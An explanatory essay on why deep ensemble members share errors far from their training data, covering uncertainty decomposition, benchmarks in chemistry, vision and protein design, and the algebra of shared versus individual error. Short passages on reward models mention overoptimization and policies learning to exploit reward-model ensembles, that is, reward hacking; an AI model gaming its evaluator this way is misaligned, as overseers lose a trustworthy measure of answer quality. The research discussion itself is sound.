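# Why Deep Ensemble Members Make the Same Errors Far from Their Training Data

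## What is a deep ensemble, and what is its disagreement supposed to show?

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that learn the same task separately and whose predictions the user combines, usually by averaging. The average tends to be more accurate than a single network's prediction, which was the original reason for building ensembles. Ensembles are also used to flag predictions that may be unreliable. A single network returns a number for any input in the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data, and that number doesn't show how reliable it is. With an ensemble, the user can measure the spread of the members' predictions on one input, usually as a variance or standard deviation. This spread is called disagreement, and when it is large, the user concludes that the networks had too little training data about inputs of that kind.

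Members can all make the same error. Their predictions then lie close together, so the user sees no disagreement and has no reason to doubt them.

### The recipe

The deep ensemble in its present form goes back to *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). At the time, researchers who wanted uncertainty estimates mostly used Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) instead of a single setting. These are slow to train and need large changes to the usual training procedure. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the cruder method of training an ordinary network several times. Each member learns from the full training set, and only the random starting weights and the random order of the training examples differ between members.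 Members don't exchange information, so they can train in parallel. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five members as the default.

Older ensemble methods also varied the data. In bagging, each member trains on examples drawn at random with replacement, so it sees on average only about 63% of the distinct examples in the original set. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling the data gave enough variety without it. The members of a standard deep ensemble therefore share their architecture, training objective and data, and differ only by chance.

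Why chance should be enough was the subject of a later study by Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*. With a finite training set, many settings of the weights fit the observations equally well, and training from different starting points ends at different settings. The study compared networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Snapshots from late in one training run labelled the images much alike. Networks from separate runs reached similar accuracy but differed from one another on many more images. (The 2016 recipe also had an optional step, adversarial training, which adds slightly perturbed examples to the data. Fort and colleagues left it out.)

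### Mean, variance and two kinds of uncertainty

For an input $x$ and $M$ members with predictions $f_1(x), \dots, f_M(x)$, the ensemble's prediction is the mean and its disagreement is the variance around that mean:

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(f_m(x) - \mu(x)\big)^2 .$$

In the original recipe each member outputs two numbers, a predicted value $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$ for how much the measurement itself scatters. The total variance of the combined prediction then splits into two terms:

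$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \big(\mu_m(x) - \mu_*(x)\big)^2 ,$$

where $\mu_*$ is the mean of the $\mu_m$. The first term is the noise that the members expect on average, and the second is their disagreement.

Uncertainty in a prediction can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data. Two measurements of the same protein's yield will differ a little, and further measurements do not make the next one exactly predictable. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the process that produced the data, and it should shrink as data accumulate. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, someone who knew the exact probability of every outcome for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if the outcome were still a matter of chance. The boundary between the two kinds can move,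 since recording one more property of each sample may explain some of what looked like noise. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) notes that ensembles are the standard practical way to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

Many users skip the first term and use disagreement alone. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warned against this. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, they got poorer uncertainty estimates from the spread of five networks' predictions alone than from networks that also learned the noise.

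### Why members should differ where data are absent

A novel, or out-of-distribution, input is one unlike the training data. For a network trained on handwritten digits, a picture of a letter is novel, but a new picture of a handwritten 7 is not. The 2016 paper trained ensembles on digits and then tested them on letters. As the number of members grew, the combined prediction on letters became less confident, as it should, because no digit is the right answer. But the members disagreed more on some letters than on others, and they agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

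Ensemble members are expected to agree near their training data and disagree far from it. Training adjusts each member's weights to reduce its error on the training examples. A member that predicted poorly at an input surrounded by examples would also have a large error on those examples, so training pulls all members towards roughly the same answer there. Far from the examples, no term in the training objective depends on the correct value. A member's prediction there is a by-product of weights that fit the data elsewhere, and those weights depend on a random start, so the predictions should scatter. Similarly, if five people drew a smooth curve through the same dots on the left half of a page and continued to the right edge, their curves would run close together among the dots and, one would think, fan out afterwards.

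*Microdroplet Generator Surrogate Enhancement and Inverse Design Through an Uncertainty-Guided Framework* (2026) states that members "agree where the data constrain the prediction", and uses their disagreement to choose which designs to simulate next. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, gives a more guarded account. Computing the disagreement involves no comparison with the training inputs, so it doesn't measure how far a new input lies from the data. Disagreement grows with novelty only if the members respond differently to novel inputs, which has to be checked by experiment.

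Relying on disagreement between ensemble members assumes that nothing constrains their predictions where there are no training data, so they should differ there. This reasoning is weak because something other than the data could still constrain them.

### Surrogates and reward models

The assumption matters most when someone searches for inputs with high predictions. A surrogate is a model trained on measured examples that stands in for an expensive measurement when designs are chosen. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the common routine. A network $f_\phi$ first learns to predict the measured values of the designs in a fixed dataset. An optimizer then takes a design and changes it in small steps of size $\eta$, each in the direction that raises the network's output:

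$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x f_\phi(x_t).$$

Offline data-driven optimization aims to find a design better than any in the dataset, so its search routinely produces inputs outside the region the data cover. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) notes that an ordinary surrogate model can overestimate the quality of designs there.

Language models have a close counterpart. A reward model is a network trained on human preferences that scores a language model's answers. In the standard setup, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model $r$ learns scores that make their choices likely:

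$$P(\text{answer } a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}} .$$

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single score. The policy is the language model that is trained, or whose answers are filtered, to score highly on the reward model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights until high-scoring answers become more likely. Best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes it as drawing n candidate answers, scoring each and keeping the highest-scoring one. In both methods, the reward model's scores replace human judgement, as a surrogate model's predictions replace laboratory measurements.

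When a policy is optimized far enough against a reward model, its true quality starts to fall while the reward model's score still rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) named this overoptimization. Ensembles of reward models were one proposed defence, but policies have learned to exploit the ensembles too.

### Disagreement in current use

Biological design shows how the assumption enters practice. Cells read messenger RNA in three-letter units, codons, and several codons can stand for the same building block of a protein. The antibody trastuzumab alone has on the order of $10^{300}$ equivalent encodings, with different yields. To search among such encodings, Caron, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Predictor-Guided Latent Space Codon Optimization for Maximizing Protein Expression*, trained an ensemble of ten networks to predict yield and optimized the score

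$$U(x) = \mu(x) - \lambda\,\sigma(x),$$

the mean minus a multiple of the spread. They state the reason outright: members disagree in regions that the training data under-represent, so subtracting the spread should keep the search away from sequences where the prediction is too optimistic.

For 54 antibodies, setting $\lambda = 1$ instead of 0 lowered the average predicted yield only slightly, from 9.59 to 9.16 (in units of light absorbance, a proxy for the amount of protein). The ensemble members disagreed little on the optimized sequences that Caron and colleagues examined, and the team took this as confirmation that the search had stayed close to the training data. That doesn't follow, because members that agree on familiar sequences may also agree on unfamiliar ones, and all ten build on the same pretrained encoder. Two other predictors, which were not used in the search, predicted yields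 of 4.40 and 3.49 for the same sequences, less than half the ensemble's figure. Caron and colleagues point out that the predictors broadly agree on which sequences are better. This gives some support to the ranking but little to the predicted yields themselves, and without laboratory measurements of the new sequences, nobody can yet tell which prediction is closest to the truth.

*Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (Rimon, Janmohamed and colleagues, November 2026) interprets the spread in the same way. The researchers use ten networks with different random starting weights and attribute disagreement among them to the dataset's limited coverage. They treat the mean and variance of the predictions as those of a normal distribution and compute the probability that a design's true value exceeds a threshold, rather than subtracting the spread.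 More disagreement lowers this probability when the mean is above the threshold and raises it when the mean is below. They also add a term for biological plausibility from a model pretrained on large sequence collections, because many unfamiliar sequences are biologically invalid and disagreement does not identify which ones.

The practice extends beyond biology. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) applies a five-member ensemble to plasma in fusion reactors. The members' disagreement grew with distance from the centre of the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean that the two orderings match perfectly), and the paper recommends using it as "a warning signal rather than a certificate". This caution is reasonable because disagreement often fails to track error on novel inputs. In *The Intervention Gap in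 Latent World Models* (2026), the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.678 near the training data and 0.027 away from it.

### Reading five predictions

In this invented example, a five-member ensemble predicts the yields of three protein designs in grams per litre, and a laboratory later measures all three.

| Design | Five predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation | Measured yield |
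|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4.1, 4.0, 4.2, 4.1, 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.06 | 4.04 | 4.0 |
| Novel, predictions scattered | 2.0, 8.0, 5.0, 3.0, 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.28 | 2.72 | 3.1 |
| Novel, predictions close | 7.0, 7.1, 6.9, 7.1, 6.9 | 7.0 | 0.09 | 6.91 | 2.5 |

The familiar design resembles many in the training set, and the members' predictions for it nearly coincide, so a user would be right to accept 4.1. Predictions for the other design are scattered around a higher mean, 5.0, but a user could sensibly subtract the standard deviation and rank that design below the familiar one. A user with money for one more experiment could also sensibly measure the other design, reasoning that a new data point is most useful where the members disagree.

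With the close predictions, the spread gives no warning because it is about as small as for the familiar design. The mean is far higher, so the unfamiliar design ranks first both before and after the penalty. It then yields 2.5, which means every member's prediction was too high by between 4.4 and 4.6, and their average by 4.5.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides the error that members make from lack of knowledge into a visible part, which appears as spread, and an invisible part, which remains in the combined prediction. For the third design, nearly all of this error is invisible. Young proved that the visible part can vanish altogether. In one experiment, the disagreement of eight-member ensembles fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. Young's networks converged on a suitably hedged answer,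 but the five in the table converged on a confident and wrong one, even though they started from different random weights and no measurement near that design pushed any of them towards 7. Why did they all converge on the same wrong answer, and how often does that happen?

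## How well does disagreement track error on novel inputs?

To find out how often members share an error, researchers choose novel inputs whose correct answers they can calculate or measure, and compare the members' disagreement with the actual error. Disagreement can rank inputs, so that the predictions with the largest spread are also the worst. Researchers usually measure this with the rank correlation between disagreement and error, which is 0 if the two orderings are unrelated and negative if they run in opposite directions. Disagreement can also indicate the size of the error. If it does, the ensemble is well calibrated, and the correct value lies within two standard deviations of the mean prediction about 95% of the time. Some ensembles rank inputs well but are badly calibrated.

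### Stretched and compressed crystals

Chemists can calculate the energy of a group of atoms from quantum mechanics, usually with density functional theory, but this takes too long for large systems. A neural interatomic potential approximates the calculation by predicting the energy from the positions of the atoms. The slope of that energy gives the force on each atom.

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained potentials for carbon on 4,788 arrangements of atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene (the one-atom-thick sheets that make up graphite). They compared four ensembles of 100 members each. In the standard ensemble, the members started from different random weights. In the bootstrap ensemble, each member learned from a resampled dataset, as in bagging. Each member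 of the dropout ensemble was the same trained network with about a tenth of its units switched off at random. The snapshot ensemble was made up of copies of one network saved at different points late in its training.

On test arrangements that resembled the training data, all four ensembles predicted energies with typical errors of 6 to 9 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The average disagreement was about as large as the average error. But the two were only weakly correlated across individual arrangements, except in the bootstrap ensemble, which was often overconfident about forces.

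To test novel inputs, the team took perfect crystals and changed the spacing between atoms by up to 10% in either direction. The correct energies form a bowl-shaped curve with its lowest point at the crystal's natural spacing. For graphene and graphite, the predictions were good near that point, and the correct values lay within one standard deviation of them. Under strong compression or stretching, the error grew faster than the disagreement. For diamond, most of the correct values lay more than one standard deviation from the predictions, and the predicted energy of a stretched crystal flattened out where it should have risen, yet the members still agreed closely. The training set included 759 arrangements of diamond, but these were crystals in thermal motion, and their atomic surroundings hardly overlapped with those in the stretched and compressed crystals. A user who knew only that the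 potential was trained on diamond would have had no reason to expect these errors.

In all four ensembles and all three materials, disagreement rose a little as the spacing left the range of the training data, then levelled off or fell while the error kept increasing. For graphene and graphite, this became visible only when the team extended the range to 20%. A small spread could therefore mean that a crystal was similar to the training data or extremely different from it. The team also calculated vibration frequencies, and for diamond the bands were wide but still missed the correct values.

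Kurniawan and colleagues looked for a simple cause of the overconfidence but did not find one. Their networks used the hyperbolic tangent, an activation function whose output flattens for large inputs, so very unusual crystals might push every member to the same extreme values. The outputs were at their extremes in strongly compressed graphene, but also at the natural spacing, where training data were plentiful. SchNet, a network of a different design, was also overconfident, and in some cases its disagreement levelled off too. Switching off more units in the dropout ensemble widened the uncertainty band for stretched diamond but made little difference for compressed diamond. With 80% of the units off, the network predicted almost the same energy at every spacing.

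### Novel images

An image classifier returns a probability for each class, so an ensemble's prediction can be uncertain in two ways. Each member may spread its probability over several classes, or the members may assign high probability to different classes. Researchers measure the uncertainty of a single member by the entropy of its prediction, which is highest when all classes have the same probability. They measure disagreement by mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions.

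Mutual information was a common recommendation for detecting novel images in 2022. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested this advice with five image classifiers of a standard design, ResNet-50, trained on 200 classes from the ImageNet photograph collection. They used nine sets of novel images, including wildlife photographs, colonoscopy frames and random noise. For each score, they set a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group (novel or familiar) and recorded the percentage of the other group that it misclassified, so lower percentages are better.

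| Score | Average of nine sets | Wildlife photographs (iNaturalist) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 62 | 59 |
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 79 | 90 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 58 | 57 |
| Average entropy of the members | 57 | 52 |
| Average energy of the members | 43 | 40 |

Disagreement among five networks detected novel images less well than the entropy of a single network's predictions. This happened because most novel images led every member to spread its probability over many classes, which limits how much the predictions can differ. If all five spread their probability evenly over the 200 classes, each prediction has maximum entropy, but the predictions are identical, so disagreement, measured by mutual information, is zero. In these experiments, the user could still detect many novel images from the entropies. A surrogate or reward model that returns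 a single number provides no such entropy, so the failure of disagreement is more serious there.

Mutual information was the best score on only one of the nine sets, ImageNet-O, whose creators selected novel images that a trained ResNet classified with confidence. Xia and Bouganis suspect that the ensemble members were also confident about these images, and so could contradict one another. This result is encouraging because confident errors are the ones users most need to catch. But the images were selected using only one network, so the result may not hold for images that fool all five members.

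The ensemble still beat single networks when Xia and Bouganis averaged the members' own scores. They attribute this to different members failing to recognize different novel images, so that averaging corrects some of the mistakes. The best score was energy, which is calculated from a network's raw outputs before they are converted into probabilities.

Later results are more favourable to disagreement. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that mutual information separated novel images from ImageNet better than two other measures of epistemic uncertainty. This is only a weak test of Xia and Bouganis's finding, because the comparison did not include plain entropy and the predictions came from dropout and another approximation, not from separately trained networks. *probly* (2026) is more relevant. In its comparison on iNaturalist and a set of texture images, the epistemic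 uncertainty of a deep ensemble was clearly a better detector than a single network. The poor result of 2022 evidently does not hold for every ensemble of image classifiers.

### From mild to severe novelty

Protein engineers can control how novel their test inputs are by counting mutations. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* (Greenman, Amini and Yang, 2025) used this to compare seven methods, including an ensemble of five convolutional networks, on eight prediction tasks. In the easiest tasks, the training and test proteins were random samples from the same dataset. In one of the hardest, the networks trained on single-mutation variants of a small antibody-binding protein and then predicted the properties of variants with several mutations.

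On the hardest tasks, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was near zero for most methods, and some correlations across the benchmark were negative. Two methods that train a single network to output its own uncertainty mostly ranked errors best under mild and moderate novelty, but at least one of them also did poorly on severely novel proteins. The ensemble was often among the most accurate of the convolutional networks but also among the worst calibrated. Averaging its members' predictions improved accuracy, but the spread of those predictions was a poor guide to the remaining error.

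Training on more data might make disagreement a better guide to error. Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, studied potentials pretrained on at least 1.5 million crystal structures. They left each potential unchanged and trained 16 to 64 new output layers on top of it, each from different random starting weights. The members of such a shallow ensemble share almost the whole network, so they have less room to differ than the members of a deep ensemble.

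On familiar crystals, the rank correlation between disagreement and error reached 0.64. The novel task was to predict how strongly molecules bind to surfaces, in seven datasets. With the smaller training set, the shallow ensemble's correlation was negative in four of the seven, so discarding the predictions with the most disagreement would have tended to leave the worse ones. With a more broadly trained potential and output layers trained on over 10 million further structures, the correlation was negative in one dataset. The datasets where this method and two others still had negative correlations contained medium-sized organic molecules, which have little in common with inorganic crystals.

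Schmid and colleagues then trained the output layers further on part of the two hardest datasets and tested them on the molecules they had left out. All the correlations became positive. A modest number of molecules from the new area (about 600 in one case and 1,550 in the other) was enough to make disagreement informative there, but their correct energies had to be calculated first. Without such examples, the estimated size of the error was also unreliable. For some models, a measure of miscalibration with a maximum of 0.5 averaged more than 0.35.

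### Why larger networks may disagree less

Disagreement also depends on the design of the networks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts from a simple observation about averages. Suppose that the predictions of separately trained networks for some input have variance $v$. If someone groups the networks into ensembles of $M$ and compares only the averages of the groups, the variance between groups is about

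$$\frac{v}{M},$$

which goes to zero as the groups grow. The networks have the same training data as before and know no more about the input.

Kirsch demonstrated the effect with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers as novel inputs. Kirsch divided the classifiers into groups of increasing size, from 12 pairs to 2 groups of twelve. As the groups grew, they disagreed less with each other, and detection of the house numbers gradually got worse. Part of the decline in detection could come from having fewer groups to compare. But in a small regression problem, Kirsch kept the number of groups at ten, and disagreement still fell as the groups grew, even far from the training data.

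Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network, one with many units in each layer, behaves like an average of many smaller networks. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would agree because each is already like an average. To test this, Kirsch trained ten-member ensembles of increasing width on handwritten digits. As width increased, accuracy hardly changed, but the members disagreed less on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and house numbers.

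In this experiment, wider networks were slightly better at telling clothing from digits even though they disagreed less, because disagreement fell on both kinds of image and their order stayed the same. An earlier study by Fellaji and Pennerath, which Kirsch reproduced in part, found that detection became much worse with width on CIFAR-10. In either case, a threshold or penalty chosen for small networks may be far too lenient for large ones.

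Kirsch next looked for smaller networks inside a large one, searching one of the widest digit classifiers for ten subsets of its weights that differed as much as possible while each still classified the training digits well. The ten sub-models disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. As Kirsch acknowledges, this is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it. The search rewarded subsets for being different, so it shows that a wide network contains sub-models that disagree, but not whether the network normally averages them. The sub-models also detected novel images less well than the original network's entropy did. A similar attempt with large ImageNet classifiers split each image into tiles and compared the predictions for them, with mixed results.

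Averaging within the network may also explain why ensembles do badly on graphs, such as road maps and molecules. Each layer of a graph neural network combines information from neighbouring points, which tends to smooth out differences. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy tested five-member ensembles on eight datasets in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026). Compared with one network, the ensembles typically assigned about 5% more likelihood to the correct values in regression and less than 1% more in classification. The usual gain for image networks is around 20%. The gains were no larger on novel inputs, which were tested for two of the datasets. For traffic speeds on a road network, a constant guess with a fixed error margin scored better on likelihood than the ensemble, because the ensemble's margins were far too narrow.

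Even in a linear model, the size of an ensemble's disagreement can depend on an arbitrary choice, the scale of the random starting weights. Young considers a model that is linear in its inputs and fits the training data exactly. Let $P_N x$ be the part of a new input $x$ that lies in directions the training data don't cover. The correct variance of the prediction is $\tau^2 \lVert P_N x \rVert^2$, where $\tau$ describes how large the weights could plausibly be before anyone has seen data. The ensemble's disagreement is $\alpha^2 \lVert P_N x \rVert^2$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting weights. The disagreement therefore differs from the correct variance by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which can be arbitrarily large or small. This factor is the same for every input, so disagreement would still rank inputs correctly in this linear case.

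### Where disagreement has helped

Active learning requires only a good ranking of inputs by uncertainty, because researchers repeatedly choose the inputs about which a model is least certain, obtain the correct answers and train the model again. Schran, Brezina and Marsalek (2020), in *Committee neural network potentials control generalization errors and enable active learning*, used this method to build a potential for water from an ensemble of eight networks (chemists often call an ensemble a committee). They began with 20 random snapshots from a simulation of liquid water and in each round added the 10 on which the members disagreed most about the forces. With roughly 100 snapshots, the ensemble's typical error in the predicted forces had fallen from about 60 to 42 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, compared with an average of 48 for single members.

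The team then extended the potential step by step to hotter and compressed water, two forms of ice, and the surface between water and air. The final version needed only 814 quantum-mechanical calculations. When the first version, trained only on the interior of liquid water, simulated a surface, the ensemble members disagreed most about the surface atoms, which were new to them.

Schran and colleagues also used disagreement to keep simulations out of unfamiliar territory. They added an artificial energy

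$$E^{(b)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,k\,(\sigma_E - \sigma_0)^2 \quad \text{whenever } \sigma_E > \sigma_0,$$

where $\sigma_E$ is the disagreement about the total energy, $\sigma_0$ a threshold and $k$ the strength of the effect. The extra energy acts as a slope that pushes the atoms back towards arrangements on which the members agree. A simulation moves in small steps, so it has to pass through the border region before it can reach anything more extreme. In the carbon experiments disagreement did rise at the border, so a barrier of this kind might work even if the members agree again further out. A search that jumps directly to distant designs would get no such protection.

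Unwarranted disagreement also does little harm in active learning, because researchers check every input they select. If the members disagree about an input that the ensemble already predicts accurately, the researchers run one unnecessary calculation. Errors that the members share can still go unnoticed. The final tests on water could have missed them too, because the 8,000 test arrangements came from simulations with the finished potential.

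In the protein benchmark, choosing training examples by uncertainty sometimes beat choosing them at random, mostly in later rounds. Greenman and colleagues also searched for the best proteins, which is closer to what a designer wants. Methods that used uncertainty nearly always beat random choice but never beat picking the proteins with the highest predictions. The team suggests that the uncertainty estimates were too poor or that the tasks were too easy to require them.

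Ensembles have done well against other methods in some physical problems. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) examines neural networks that approximate the effect of turbulence in fluid simulations. The networks were trained on one part of the input range, and their largest error was not at the point furthest from that data. The deep ensemble's uncertainty matched this pattern better than the other methods, whose uncertainty grew with distance. An exact Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases its uncertainty on distance from known examples, gave the best estimates overall. The ensemble came second, but it was overconfident at the edge of the training data.

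Distance from the training data is not a reliable substitute for disagreement. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, a paper on networks that predict the movements of simulated robots, disagreement in one family of networks had a rank correlation with error of 0.776. The correlation was 0.521 for distance and 0.756 for the two combined, slightly worse than disagreement alone. Distance can also miss unfamiliar inputs. According to *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a Gaussian process that works on a network's internal features cannot detect an unfamiliar shape if the network maps it to the same features as a familiar one.

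### Distance from the data matters more than dimension

Xia and Bouganis note that researchers usually demonstrate the growth of disagreement on toy problems with few dimensions. The failures on images and proteins suggest that disagreement may not grow the same way on inputs with many dimensions, but the number of dimensions does not explain the results for atoms. Two directions account for 98% of the variation in the carbon training data, and stretching a crystal changes a single number, yet disagreement levelled off or fell. Disagreement was useful in the water simulations, which involved hundreds of molecules and new conditions that the team had deliberately kept close to the old ones.

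An input's distance from the training data better predicts whether disagreement will track error. Disagreement ranked errors best on familiar or mildly novel inputs and became uninformative for severely mutated proteins and extremely compressed crystals. In the robot study, one family of networks ranked errors less well as the starting situations became less familiar, and separately as the actions did. The networks also matter, since other families in that study still ranked errors usefully across a similar range of situations and actions. Kahle and Zipoli reported in 2022 that the reliability of ensembles of potentials varied greatly with the atoms and the network design.

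A user rarely knows whether a new input is mildly or severely novel. The researchers in these studies could tell where disagreement stopped tracking error because they had the correct answers. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* recommends deliberately unfamiliar test cases, but these cover only the kinds of novelty that the engineers thought of, and an optimizer may find others.

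## Why can disagreement not reveal an error that all members share?

Disagreement depends only on the differences between the members' predictions. If every member overestimates a protein's yield by exactly 4 grams per litre, those differences are the same as if every member were right. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives the consequences for ensembles that score language models' answers, but the algebra applies to any ensemble that predicts a number.

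### Shared and individual error

Let $y(x)$ be the correct value for an input $x$, and $f_j(x)$ the prediction of member $j$ in an ensemble of $J$ members. Then

$$f_j(x) = y(x) + c(x) + u_j(x),$$

where the shared error $c(x)$ is the same for every member and the individual error $u_j(x)$ belongs to member $j$ alone. In a standard deep ensemble, this split has a concrete meaning. Suppose someone trained the same network on the same data thousands of times, each time from new random weights. The average error of all those networks at $x$ would be $c(x)$, and $u_j(x)$ is how far one particular network lies from that average. Because the random starts are independent of one another, the individual errors at any given input are independent too.

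The error of the ensemble's mean prediction $\mu(x)$ is $c(x) + \bar{u}(x)$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average of the individual errors. But subtracting the mean from one member's prediction gives

$$f_j(x) - \mu(x) = u_j(x) - \bar{u}(x).$$

The correct value and the shared error have both cancelled. Disagreement is the average square of these differences, so $c$ has no effect on it.

Afrin and Shihab calculate how large the two quantities are on average over a set of candidates. They set aside any overestimate that is the same for all candidates, since it raises every score equally and doesn't change which candidate wins. If the remaining shared and individual errors are independent,

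$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The factor $(J-1)/J$ appears because the mean is calculated from the members themselves, which makes their distances from it slightly smaller. As the ensemble grows, $\mathrm{Var}(u)/J$ shrinks towards zero, which is why an ensemble is usually more accurate than one network, but $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ does not change. Even a hundred members would give a precise estimate only of $\mathrm{Var}(u)$, and no estimate of $\mathrm{Var}(c)$.

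### The effective number of members

It is often more convenient to work with the error correlation $\rho$, which measures how strongly the errors of two members move together. If every member has the same error variance $\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(u)$, the correlation is the shared fraction of it, $\rho = \mathrm{Var}(c)/\sigma^2$. The two formulas become

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

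An average of $n$ independent members would have an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting this equal to the actual variance and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of members:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}.$$

Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview people in clusters, because ten members of one family provide less information than ten strangers. As $J$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$ and never exceeds it. The table shows some cases with $\sigma^2 = 1$.

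| Members | Error correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective number | Ceiling 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 | none |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.27 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.802 | 0.198 | 1.247 | 1.25 |

When the members' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five members is barely better than using one, and adding another 95 hardly helps. The error variance of the five-member mean is more than four times what it would be if the errors were independent, but the variance between members' predictions is only a fifth as large.

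In every row, the error variance and the disagreement add up to 1. This follows from Afrin and Shihab's proof that the expected disagreement equals $\sigma^2$ minus the error variance of the mean. If two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree more therefore has the more accurate average prediction, and choosing the one with less disagreement would mean choosing the worse ensemble.

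Users normally compare inputs with a fixed ensemble, though, and disagreement can still be a useful guide because $\sigma^2$ differs from input to input. If the shared and individual errors both grow as inputs become less familiar, the members disagree most where their mean prediction is least accurate. In the experiments on stretched and compressed carbon crystals, the error kept growing after the disagreement had levelled off, as it would if only the shared error were still growing.

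### Why the predictions alone cannot settle it

Replacing the variance with another statistic of the members' predictions would not reveal a shared error. In the invented example with three protein designs, five networks predicted yields between 6.9 and 7.1 for a design that yielded 2.5. If the laboratory had measured 7.0, the five predictions and any statistic computed from them would have been the same, but the shared error would have been zero.

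Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and call it the identification limit. Take any function $h(x)$, add it to the correct value and subtract it from every member's error. (Since they treat constant overestimates separately, $h$ has to average zero over the candidates.) Then

$$\big(y(x) + h(x)\big) + \big(c(x) - h(x)\big) + u_j(x) = f_j(x).$$

The shared error is different, but every prediction is unchanged, and so is anything a user could calculate from the predictions, including the output of another network trained to interpret them. To measure the shared error, the user needs an external check or an assumption about which values are plausible. A biochemist who knows that no similar protein has ever yielded more than 5 grams per litre could reject a prediction of 7, but this knowledge comes from outside the ensemble. Measured examples provide an external check near the training data,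 but far from it there are none to rule out a large $h$.

In statistics, the shared error corresponds to bias and the individual error to variance. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because they leave out bias. They trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left and is smooth on the right. Regularization, which discourages networks from fitting complicated functions, kept the members from following the oscillations. The members all made similar errors there and disagreed little, even though the region was within the range of the training data.

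Each network also predicted how noisy the measurements were. The measurements on the left had almost no noise, but the networks predicted a lot because their training treated their own error as noise. A user who looked at the total variance would get some warning, but would wrongly attribute it to noisy measurements. Jiménez and colleagues add that an ensemble trained on one dataset can't show how much the predictions would change with another sample of data. The shared error therefore includes errors caused by chance features of that one sample.

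In reply, *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves that the spread of a calibrated model cannot represent bias, but argues that users can still trust such a model locally, wherever the calibration holds. This correction is fair for familiar inputs but helps less for novel ones, because checking the calibration there requires correct answers that the user doesn't have.

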